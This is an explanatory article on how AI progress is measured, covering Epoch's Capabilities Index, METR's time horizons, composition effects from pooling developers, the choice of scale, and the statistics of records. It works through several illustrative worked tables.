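# Aggregate and per-model trends in AI capability progress

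## What a frontier trend measures and what a per-model trend measures

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that they give to each new model. A typical chart plots each model's score against its release date and draws a line through the highest scores. The models come from several companies. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on an index that the research institute Epoch AI maintains. By November 2026, two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were at the top, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). The line through the highest scores therefore moves between companies, and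 its steady rise need not match the progress of any one of them.

### The frontier and the two meanings of "per-model trend"

The frontier at a given date is the best score that any model released up to that date has reached. If s(m) is the score of model m, then

F(t) = max s(m), over all models m released by date t.

The highest score to date cannot fall, and a release that scores below it leaves it unchanged. A record model is one that scored higher than every earlier release when it came out. Records now change hands quickly. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and that the lead then changed hands 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

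An aggregate trend is a line fitted to models pooled from many developers, usually only those that set records, which can exclude many models. For example, the first set of estimates from METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that tests AI systems, covered 33 models, of which 17 counted as state of the art. In January 2026, METR re-estimated only 14 models. It left out some of the others because they had been far from the frontier at release and were unlikely to change the trend.

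A pooled figure can change because different models are in the pool, which is called a composition effect. If a new company's first model beats everything on the market, the frontier jumps even though no developer has improved on its own earlier work.

"Per-model trend" is a looser phrase. Developers fix a model's parameters before they release it, so strictly speaking a released model has no trend of its own, and an updated version is a new model. Epoch, for example, treats versions of GPT-4o released on different days as separate entries. Some people use the phrase to mean a developer trend, a line through one company's successive models. An example of a developer trend is METR's estimate, as reported by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that Anthropic's progress on Epoch's index since October 2025 has run at about twice its earlier rate.

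Others mean a fixed-model change, in which one unchanged model's measured score moves because testers altered its settings, its tools or its computing budget per answer. Such changes can be large. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that Epoch compared scaffolds (the programs that run a model and supply its tools) on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software. Switching scaffolds moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. METR ran five models on identical tasks under its old and new evaluation software. Its estimate rose from 122 minutes to 164 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and fell from 94 to 78 for OpenAI's o3. Much of this is random variation between runs. METR found a statistically significant difference for only two of the five models, o3 and GPT-4o, which both did better under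 the old software.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is of little use over a long period, because early models all score near zero on a hard benchmark, later models all score near 100% on an easy one, and few models are evaluated on the same benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one statistically estimated score for each model.

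The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. In its common form, the probability that a student answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a · (θ − b))),

where θ is the student's ability, b the difficulty of the question and a its discrimination. When ability equals difficulty, the student has an even chance. The discrimination governs how fast that chance changes as ability moves away from difficulty. For the ECI, Epoch puts an AI model in the place of the student and a whole benchmark in the place of the question, and the formula then gives the model's expected score on the benchmark.

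Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from an expected score of 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so the same rise takes about 13 points. (The number of points is 2 · ln 4 divided by the slope.) A gain of five ECI points can therefore raise a model's expected score much more on ARC-AGI than on WeirdML.

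A fitting program searches for the combination of abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduces the recorded scores. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with both. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* listed 59 benchmarks and 264 models in September 2026. Where testers had run a model under several settings, Epoch took the highest score on each benchmark, so testing another setting can raise a model's score but cannot lower it.

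The fit uses no release dates, compute figures or developer names, so Epoch cannot have built a straight line of ECI against time into the index. Scores are relative, because adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It says that absolute values are meaningless by themselves and that only comparisons between models are informative. It also warns that a model's score may shift slightly when new data on other models arrive, since it estimates everything jointly.

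The boldest assumption is that one number can describe a model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, concede that this cannot strictly be true but defend the assumption for its simplicity. Their prediction errors show a pattern, with Claude models doing better than expected on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a benchmark of image-based geography, where Google's Gemini models did better than expected. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a LessWrong post, gives a clearer example. Most humans score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI and near chance on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while many models show the reverse, and no single ability score can produce both orderings. Which model holds the record can also depend on the field. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra the overall lead, but on software engineering he puts it at 164 and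 Fable 5.1 at 167.

### The ECI before and after November 2026

ECI figures come from two methods. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks by least squares, with a mild penalty on extreme parameter values. On 4 November 2026, Epoch replaced this procedure with a Bayesian model. Álvarez and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, cite better-justified estimates of uncertainty and direct comparisons between models as the reasons for the change.

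The estimation method changed, but the formula for the expected score stayed the same. The Bayesian method yields a probability distribution for each model's ability, and Epoch publishes its mean with a 90% credible interval. Each benchmark now has its own noise level, which shrinks as expected scores approach 0% or 100%. To be included, a model once needed four benchmark scores, and it now needs four between 10% and 90%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are still fixed at 130 and 150, so the new method could change every model's value except those two.

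GPT-6 Astra's score shows only a small shift. An Epoch page from September 2026 gave it 167 points, while Lee's page gave it 166 a week after the change. One point is too small a difference to attribute to the new method, since an ordinary refit with new data might move the score as much. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the subject scores take benchmark difficulties from the Bayesian fit but still estimate each model's ability by the older method, and that they cannot be used to measure long-term trends within a field.

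In *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, Tim H (2026) objects to how the new edition handles perfect scores. Epoch trims them to 99.9% because its probability distribution cannot produce exactly 100%. The objection is plausible because the likelihood of a score under that distribution depends partly on the logarithm of its distance from 100%, so trimming to 99.99% instead would give the same result a different weight. Any distortion would most affect recent record-setting models, because they are the most likely to have perfect scores.

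Growth rates that Epoch published before 4 November 2026 come from the least-squares edition. For example, Ho and colleagues found that record models gained 0.55 units a year on their original scale (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. A difference of a point or two between one of these earlier rates and a rate from the Bayesian edition is not evidence that progress sped up or slowed down.

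### The time horizon

METR's measure, the time horizon, has a more tangible unit. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take humans from a second to around 30 hours. In one of the shortest, the model picks the file most likely to contain a password. Repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes a human nine minutes, and speeding up a financial testing tool with custom code for graphics chips takes eight hours. They timed experienced people on most of the tasks, ran 13 models on the tasks, and recorded how often each model succeeded.

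For each model they then fitted a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time. It has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (log h − log t))),

where t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. At t = h the probability is 50%. Kwa and colleagues describe this as item response theory turned round: the difficulty of a task is no longer something to estimate, because human time stands in for it. They also report that horizons at 80% success are roughly five times shorter than those at 50%. With natural logarithms that implies a β of about 0.86, so a model would succeed at some 36% of tasks twice as long as its horizon. A horizon of one hour does not mean that the model manages everything up to an hour and nothing beyond.

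Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizons of frontier models doubled about every seven months. METR has since revised its set of tasks, which now has 228, and changed its evaluation software. In the new estimates, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes such changes mainly to the revised tasks and random noise, and less to the software. Estimates are least certain for the models with the longest horizons. Timothy B. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 hours to 66, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and few remained that could set an upper limit.

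The two measures overlap because METR's time horizons are among the 59 benchmarks in the ECI. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so linear growth in the ECI and exponential growth in the time horizon can reflect the same progress.

### The argument from pooling

There is an argument that such trends are partly an artefact of the field's growth. It goes in four steps:

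1. The number of developers, the number of models they release, the compute they use and the money they spend all grow roughly exponentially.
2. The frontier takes the best result from that whole growing field.
3. So the frontier can follow a smooth exponential while every developer's own series is irregular.
4. So the aggregate trend is poor evidence about any single model or developer.

Spending is the easiest part of the first step to document. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold a year at OpenAI, and puts Anthropic's spending at close to 10 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026. The first step combines two kinds of growth. One is growth in the number of developers and releases, which produces more attempts at the record. The best of many attempts tends to beat the best of a few, even if no developer gets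 any better. The other is growth in the compute used for each model, which makes the attempts themselves better. If Anthropic's models improve because the company spends four times as much each year, the improvement will appear in Anthropic's own series, without pooling its models with those of other developers.

The fourth step requires distinguishing three properties of a trend. Its level is how high it is at a given date. Its slope is how fast it rises, measured in ECI points or horizon doublings per year. Its smoothness is how closely the actual records follow the fitted line, without long pauses or sudden jumps. On a weak reading, the argument is that pooling explains the frontier's smoothness; on a strong reading, it is that pooling also explains the slope, and that individual developers progress more slowly than the chart suggests.

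An invented example shows how a frontier trend differs from a per-model trend. Three developers start with scores of 100, 96 and 98, and the rows list each developer's best model released by that quarter.

| Quarter | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 96 | 98 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 102 | 98 | 102 |
| 2 | 100 | 102 | 104 | 104 |
| 3 | 106 | 102 | 104 | 106 |
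| 4 | 106 | 102 | 108 | 108 |
| 5 | 106 | 102 | 110 | 110 |
| 6 | 106 | 112 | 110 | 112 |
| 7 | 106 | 112 | 114 | 114 |
| 8 | 116 | 112 | 114 | 116 |

The frontier gains exactly two points every quarter. Developer A's score stays flat for a year and then rises ten points at once, and B's follows much the same pattern. A prediction of A's next release based on the frontier would have been badly wrong about its date and its size. Yet over the two years A, B and C each gained 16 points, and so did the frontier. The frontier's smoothness therefore came entirely from pooling the developers, which did not change the slope. Pooling also raised the average level slightly, to 108 over the nine quarters, compared with 106.7 for the best of the three developers.

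Pooling a fixed set of developers cannot make the frontier gain more over a period than the developer that leads at the end. That developer's best score equals the frontier at the end and was no higher than the frontier at the start. The frontier may well gain more than the average developer, since the one that finishes in front has usually improved a lot. The limit fails when new developers enter during the period, because they have no starting score. Pooling also occurs within a company, since a developer that releases ten models a year instead of two gets more attempts at a good one, and its own best-so-far series will climb partly for that reason.

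New companies alone could produce the same scores as the table's last column. If nine companies each release one model, in successive quarters, with scores rising in steps of 2 from 100 to 116, then no company improves on its own work and the frontier's whole slope is a composition effect. The progress is still real, because the later models are better than the earlier ones, but it is progress by the field as a whole and not by any one developer. A chart of the frontier alone looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing which company released each record model and what that company had released before.

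## How the scale and the mix of tasks shape the curve

Each point on a progress chart, even a chart of one developer's models, combines results on many tasks into one number. For the same models, the scale of that number helps determine whether the points follow a straight line or a steepening curve, and the choice of tasks helps determine how smoothly they rise.

### One improvement on three scales

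Suppose a job has many steps, an error in any step ruins it, and each new model makes half as many errors per step as the one before. If errors are independent, a model with a per-step error rate of ε completes n steps with probability (1 − ε)^n and has an even chance of finishing a job of roughly 0.69/ε steps.

| Model | Success per step | Halvings of the error rate | Job length at an even chance |
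|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0 | 7 steps |
| 2 | 95% | 1 | 14 steps |
| 3 | 97.5% | 2 | 27 steps |
| 4 | 98.75% | 3 | 55 steps |
| 5 | 99.375% | 4 | 111 steps |

Success per step rises by 5 points, then 2.5, then 1.25, so progress appears to be slowing. The number of halvings rises linearly, and the job length roughly doubles each time. All three columns describe the same five models, so whether their progress is exponential depends on which column is used.

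*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes two software engineers who use AI coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right more often, so the relevant measure is the success rate, which cannot exceed 100%. The other wants the agent to handle the longest possible task at a tolerable error rate, and task length has no ceiling. The choice of measure affects comparisons between developers. Suppose one developer spends ever more on computing while another has a fixed budget, and both benefit from better hardware and methods. The paper proves that the gap between them eventually closes on any measure with a ceiling. The gap keeps growing on the logarithm of the error rate, which by the paper's derivation falls in a straight line as the logarithm of training compute rises. Weaker developers may therefore appear to catch up on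 a chart only because the test has a maximum score.

A percentage score has to level off as it nears 100%, however fast the models improve, as the first column of the table shows. Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School, fitted exponential curves to several benchmarks. His curve for GDPval, which compares AI work with that of human experts, doubled every 237 days and stood at 87% in early March 2026, so it would have passed 100% in late April. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a Substack post, objects that a percentage cannot grow exponentially for long, and it is right that an S-shaped curve suits such scores better. It also concludes that AI itself is improving more slowly, which does not follow, because the scores would level off either way.

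The ECI and the time horizon differ in the same way. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about five ECI points, so a steady gain of 15 points a year corresponds to an eightfold increase in the horizon every year.

### Lewis's case against a privileged scale

Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that none of these scales is the true one. Saying that progress has sped up, or that one model was a bigger leap than another, requires an interval scale, on which one unit means the same amount everywhere, as a degree Celsius does. Ranking models requires much less and can be done from test results, but the size of the differences has to be established some other way.

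In the ECI, the spacing between models comes from the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same logistic curve, which the fit can only shift or stretch. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models, and any change to the scale that keeps the order fits equally well. Lewis cites a test by Ho and colleagues in which a straight line with its ends cut off fitted the scores about as well as the logistic curve (R² of 0.864 versus 0.868). He concedes that using another reasonable curve would leave the overall shape of the chart much the same.

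He also finds that ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks. Ranks would make a terrible scale, though, because a company could climb a hundred places by splitting one large advance into a hundred small upgrades, but only one place by releasing it all at once.

Lewis questions whether the time horizon is a safer measure. Although minutes have a true zero and an hour is always twice half an hour, he points out that the minutes measure how long tasks take people. Research on human test-taking finds that completion times vary roughly on a logarithmic scale, and he suggests that the time a person needs grows exponentially with a task's difficulty. A model that improved by equal steps of difficulty would then double its time horizon at regular intervals. He finds that each additional 6% of METR's tasks solved corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon.

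METR's estimates put Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. He points out that if every minute stood for the same amount of capability, this one version update would have added more than the whole history of computing before it. This reductio is effective against anyone who treats minutes as units of capability, but less so against someone who counts doublings, because on that logarithmic scale the update was a step of 1.3 doublings.

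Lewis uses the same reasoning to question the acceleration that both measures show from 2024. METR's task set combines very short software actions, which make up its easiest quarter, with longer tasks. If the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, steady improvement would appear to speed up once models could do the short ones, and growth did pick up at about that point. The ECI might have a similar divide between older and newer benchmarks. Those that appeared from 2024 onwards focus more on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where the newest models were strongest, and their fitted slopes average about 1.5 times those of older benchmarks. If both measures have this problem, their agreement would not confirm the acceleration. But a real acceleration could produce the same patterns, and Lewis himself calls his evidence far from conclusive.

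One reader of the essay replied that the ECI and the time horizon express the same thing in different units, because a constant gain on a logistic scale multiplies the odds of success by a constant factor. This is correct and removes the apparent conflict between the two charts, but it gives no reason to prefer either unit. Another reader questioned the comparison with temperature, arguing that thermometers based on a gas and on electrical conductivity agree only at the points where people calibrate them, and that engineers use whichever measure predicts the outcome they need. This objection is more serious, because it suggests that a scale can be worth using for a particular purpose without being the one true scale.

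A third reader said that almost everyone who works on these measures already agrees with Lewis. Lewis considers economic indicators the least bad option because people care about them directly. The same reader tested this preference by extrapolating Anthropic's revenue like a time horizon, which would make it equal the rest of the world's output in about three years. Revenue's trend line is therefore not safe to extend, even though revenue has a natural unit.

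A change of scale that keeps the models in the same order does not affect which model held the record, how long it held it, when a model first passed a given level, or whether a developer went a year without improving. The size of each improvement, the slope of a trend, and whether the trend bends do depend on the scale.

### From human time to difficulty

METR's method assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, so that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on METR's own data, with 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. Their simpler version has the form

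log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log t),

where p is the chance that a model completes a task that takes a human time t, α reflects the model's ability, β is a steepness common to all models, and f converts human time into difficulty. The function f may never fall, but it can rise quickly in one place and slowly in another. Every model shares the same f, so it describes the tasks and not any one model.

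The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is barely harder for the models than one that takes 3. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

To check that the flexible curve was not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from a fit to the other four. On average, the flexible curve predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy they tried. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. The two methods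 give nearly the same estimates for the strongest models, so the correction mainly changes the older part of the chart.

The exponential rise remains. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have doubled at regular intervals, and the fitting does not force this pattern, since neither METR's estimates nor the new ones use release dates. Oddly, though, a linear rescaling of the ability values from their fuller statistical model matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own corrected horizons did.

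METR's chart may therefore be closer to a chart of ability labeled in minutes. If so, the exponential trend in minutes is a straight line in ability, much like the ECI. The straight-line conversion probably also explains part of the chart's smoothness around the GPT-4 period, since a small gain in ability should have carried a model quickly across the flat band.

The conversion matters more for forecasts because METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and f could be flat or steep beyond that. Steady progress in ability would produce a sudden leap in time horizons if f were flat there, and an apparent stall in the trend if it were steep.

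### Many tasks in one score

The mix of tasks can shape a curve even if everyone agrees on the scale. In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, a model always completes a task if its ability has reached that task's threshold and always fails otherwise. Ability rises by 10 units with each release. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 100, when 60 of them lie between 40 and 50, and when most lie near the top.

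| Ability | Even thresholds | Bunched thresholds | Mostly hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| 30 | 30 | 15 | 3 |
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 5 |
| 50 | 50 | 80 | 8 |
| 60 | 60 | 84 | 13 |
| 70 | 70 | 88 | 22 |
| 80 | 80 | 92 | 36 |
| 90 | 90 | 96 | 60 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The same ten releases produce a straight line, a sudden jump and something close to an exponential. In the first column, the average rises smoothly although no single task improves gradually. In the second, the jump at the fifth release could be mistaken for a breakthrough, though ability rose by the same 10 units as at every other release. In practice, nobody could fill in the "Ability" column from the results. As Lewis notes, when every task has a sharp threshold, the results show the order of the tasks and models but not the distances between them.

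A larger number of tasks makes the average smoother if their thresholds are independent. If 100 thresholds are spread at random between 0 and 100, each release masters 10 more tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 3. With only 14 tasks, the average gain is still 10 percentage points, but the standard deviation is 8 points. If the 100 tasks come in ten families and the tasks in each family share a threshold, the standard deviation is 9.5 points, so the average over 100 related tasks can be nearly as erratic as the average over ten independent ones.

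*How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, points out that the progress on METR's chart in 2025 lay between horizons of one and four hours, where METR had only 14 tasks at the time. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* gives a similar warning about FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. If a new model solves 60 more of them, its score rises by 20 percentage points, whether it became much better at mathematics or gained one skill that 60 similar problems require. Only looking at the individual problems can show which happened.

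Real tasks resemble the sharp thresholds of the example more than one might expect. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives results for a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent completed about a third of these tasks on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate for tasks of that length therefore mostly reflects which tasks the agent can do, and only partly luck on each attempt.

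Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all 26 models. If repeated attempts were independent and METR's curve gave the right probabilities, all of a model's attempts at a task should have had the same outcome in about 60% of cases. The observed figure was 83%.

A steady rise in the average is therefore weak evidence about any particular skill. If a model's benchmark score goes from 50% to 60%, it could have gone from always failing to always passing ten tasks in a hundred, or it could have become slightly more reliable on every task. Someone who depends on one of those ten tasks would notice a sudden change in the first case and a gradual one in the second. The steady rise does indicate that no single missing skill was holding back a large share of the tasks at once, but it does not indicate which tasks models will master next. Models also do not all master tasks in the same order.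 *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* mentions two of Google's Gemini 3 models, one of which seemed to do better on FrontierMath's ordinary tiers and the other on its hardest.

### How trends differ between domains

METR measures its time horizon mainly on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The trend in these areas has held up well when the tasks changed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the revised set of tasks gave the same doubling time as the old one, 196 days, although the estimates for some models changed considerably. The two doubling times are not fully independent, because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which determine the early part of the trend line.

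In July 2025 METR extended the measurement to other domains and reported similar exponential trends with different absolute horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

*Where's my ten minute AGI* gives an example from 2025. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, people completed about 73% of the tasks and took a median of 112 seconds. The best AI systems completed just over 40%, although their horizon on METR's software tasks was then around an hour. In the other direction, the essay mentions that models could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read. METR would not count that as a long task, because many people could divide the reading among themselves.

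Growth rates also differ, though less reliably. *Think Fast* (2026) measured the horizons of models that had to answer without first writing out their reasoning. Doubling times ranged from 246 to 387 days across its categories, but some categories contained few benchmarks. Adding tasks in which models act over several turns shortened the overall doubling time by about 50 days, to 319 days. That change is small relative to the estimate's uncertainty interval of 155 to 612 days. *BRIDGE* (2026), which uses AI models' results to infer how long tasks take people, finds a doubling time of about six months across all its tasks, with horizons that differ between benchmarks.

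When domains improve at different rates, a pooled trend depends on its mix of tasks. Suppose horizons double every four months in one domain and every twelve in another. An equal mix, averaged on a logarithmic scale, gains two doublings a year. If the fast domain grows to three-quarters of the tasks, the average rises to 2.5 doublings a year, and the pooled doubling time falls from 6 months to 4.8. This composition effect can occur without a change in any model.

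A doubling time also depends on how strongly success falls with task length. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge the output of 41 models on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based work from a US government list of occupational tasks, and collected more than 60,000 ratings. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the share of output that was usable without edits rose from 60% to 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. This progress corresponds to task length doubling every 2.7 months, which is faster than METR's trend, but to the failure rate halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

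These figures differ so much because the curve in this survey is flat. Tasks ten times as long lowered the log-odds of success by only 0.27. The rise from 60% to 70% success over 15 months added 0.44 to the log-odds, enough to offset a 43-fold increase in length, or more than five doublings. On METR's tasks, a tenfold increase in length lowers the log-odds by about 2, estimated from the ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons, so the same gain in success would lengthen the horizon by a factor of less than two. A short doubling time can therefore mean that models are improving fast or that length has little to do with how hard the tasks are.

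Mertens and colleagues interpret the flat curve as a "rising tide", in which AI improves gradually across a wide range of work rather than suddenly mastering one band of task lengths after another. The data support this for averages over many tasks. They are less informative about any single task, because only five of the 41 models were tested on each example, too few to trace how performance on it changed from release to release.

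Average success also varied by occupation, from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair. In about half of the occupational groups, longer tasks were clearly harder for the models. In the others, the effect of length was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If success does not fall as tasks get longer, it does not cross 50% at any length, so there is no time horizon to plot.

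## How more developers and more releases raise the best score

Releasing more models should raise the best score even if models get no better on average, because a larger pool is more likely to include a higher scorer. The size of the effect depends on how widely the models' abilities vary and how often an exceptionally good one appears.

### The best of N models

Suppose each model's ability is an independent draw from a fixed distribution, and only the number of models, N, grows. If a single model scores x or less with probability F(x), all N do so with probability F(x)^N. That probability shrinks as N grows, so the best score gradually rises. The table gives the expected best score for two common distributions.

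| Models (N) | Normal: standard deviations above the mean | Exponential: multiples of the scale b above the minimum | Chance that the next model sets a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.93 | 9% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.19 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.49 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 9.79 | 0.01% |

If model scores are normally distributed, the expected best score among N models rises roughly as √(2 ln N). This formula overstates the best score when N is small, but the increases it gives are about right. If N grows exponentially, ln N grows linearly, so the best score rises with the square root of time and progress slows. Going from 10 models to 100 adds 0.97 standard deviations to the expected best score, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only 0.61.

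With a fatter, exponential tail, the expected maximum rises as b · ln N, so the best score rises linearly over time if N, the number of models, grows exponentially. If the natural logarithm of the time horizon has this tail, the best horizon grows in proportion to N^b, and doubling the number of models every year multiplies the best horizon by 2^b a year. In principle, a growing field could therefore produce an exponential trend in horizons without any improvement in the quality of its models.

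Economists have studied the same problem because productivity depends on the best idea found so far. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) proves a theorem for any continuous distribution. Let Z be the highest of K independent draws, and let G(x) be the probability that a single draw exceeds x. As K grows, the distribution of K · G(Z) approaches an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. G(Z), the chance that the next draw beats the current best, is therefore about 1/K times a random factor. The shape of the distribution's upper tail determines how far the maximum must rise for this chance to fall in proportion to 1/K.

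In a Pareto distribution, G(x) = x^(−β), and the maximum grows in proportion to K^(1/β). If the number of draws grows at rate g, the maximum grows at rate g/β. Jones credits this result to the economist Samuel Kortum, who argued in 1997 that exponential growth requires a Pareto tail when the number of draws grows exponentially. The result for horizons above is the same, because a horizon whose logarithm has an exponential tail of scale b has a Pareto tail with β = 1/b.

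Jones shows that thinner tails are enough if the number of draws grows much faster. Researchers can combine n ingredients into 2^n recipes, and if n grows exponentially, the best recipe improves exponentially even when quality follows a normal distribution. The number of released AI models has grown far more slowly than that. Developers may try far more combinations of methods internally than they release, but each trial uses computing power, and more computing power also makes better models possible.

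### How much extra releases could add

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts 8 flagship releases from seven major developers in 2023 and 23 between January and mid-July 2026, a rate of at most 46 a year. If model scores are normally distributed, the expected best of 8 models is 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected best of 46 is 2.21. The extra releases therefore raise the expected best score by only about 0.8 standard deviations.

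Converting this into ECI points requires knowing how much real models' scores vary. Epoch AI has published a table of release dates, developers and ECI scores for the models it had scored by mid-August 2026 under its older least-squares method. The scores of the 41 models from the first half of 2026 have a standard deviation of 5.3 points, so 0.8 standard deviations is about 4 points. For comparison, the frontier rose by 36 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

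An exponential tail could produce a larger effect, but not the whole trend. If N doubles every year, b would have to be 3 for the best horizon to grow eightfold a year, because 2^3 = 8. One in ten models would then have more than 1,000 times the base horizon, since e^(−6.9/3) is about 0.1. A factor of 1,000 is ten doublings, or about 50 ECI points, but the 41 models from early 2026 span only 20 points from the weakest to the strongest.

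Their scores suggest a much smaller b. With an exponential tail, the models above any threshold exceed it by b points on average. Twenty of the 41 models scored above the median of 149.4, by 5.7 points on average, and seven scored above 156, by 2.8 points on average. The tail therefore seems thinner than exponential, although seven models are few. If b were between 2.8 and 5.7 points, each doubling of N would add 2 to 4 points, and going from 8 releases a year to 46 would add 5 to 10.

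Together with the normal estimate, this gives a range of 4 to 10 points out of 36. The upper end is generous, because the spread in Epoch's table includes half a year of ordinary progress and small, cheap models that were never contenders for the best score.

All these figures apply to independent draws, but AI models are not independent. Developers copy each other's published methods, train on much of the same text and often build a new model on an old one. If the abilities of any two models have correlation ρ, the expected lead of the best over the mean shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, the gain of 0.8 standard deviations falls to less than 0.6. Ten variants from one company therefore raise the expected maximum less than ten models from companies working separately would.

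### How often records should fall

The dates of records give another way to test whether the number of developers and releases alone explains a trend. Krug explains in *Records in a changing world* that the latest of n independent draws from one distribution is as likely as any other to be the highest, so it sets a record with probability 1/n. The expected number of records among n draws is about ln n + 0.58. Neither result depends on the shape of the distribution.

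Krug also describes a model by the statistician Mark Yang, in which the number of competitors grows. If N_n new competitors appear in period n, the probability that one of them sets a record is

P_n = N_n / (N_1 + N_2 + … + N_n).

If the number of competitors grows by a factor a each period, this probability tends to 1 − 1/a, so records can keep coming at a steady rate indefinitely. With a constant number of competitors, the probability would fall towards zero.

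Yang devised the model to explain why Olympic records are broken so often. He estimated that the population grew by about 8% between Games, which gives each event a 7% chance of a record at each Games, or about one record every 54 years. Real records were much more frequent, so he concluded that population growth could not explain them.

The number of AI models has grown much faster than the number of athletes. By Segreto's counts, the chance that the best flagship so far came from the latest period was 12 in 20 for 2024, 24 in 44 for 2025 and 23 in 67 for 2026. Yang's model treats records in different periods as independent, so the chance of a new record in all three is about one in nine. A frontier chart with one point a year could therefore rise every year through luck and the growing number of models alone.

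The number of records within each year is much harder to explain in this way. Epoch's table contains about 225 models from GPT-4 onwards. If they were independent draws from a fixed distribution, we would expect 6 records, with a standard deviation of about 2, however unevenly the releases were spaced. The table contains 18, or about five a year. The total number of models would have had to grow roughly 150-fold every year for a fixed distribution to produce records at that rate.

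The number of records rules out a fixed distribution but does not establish steady improvement. *Records in stochastic processes* (Wergen, 2012) reviews results for random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. A walk of 225 steps with no upward tendency produces about 17 records on average. If each model's score were its predecessor's plus a random change, the number of records would be weak evidence of whether developers were reliably improving their models.

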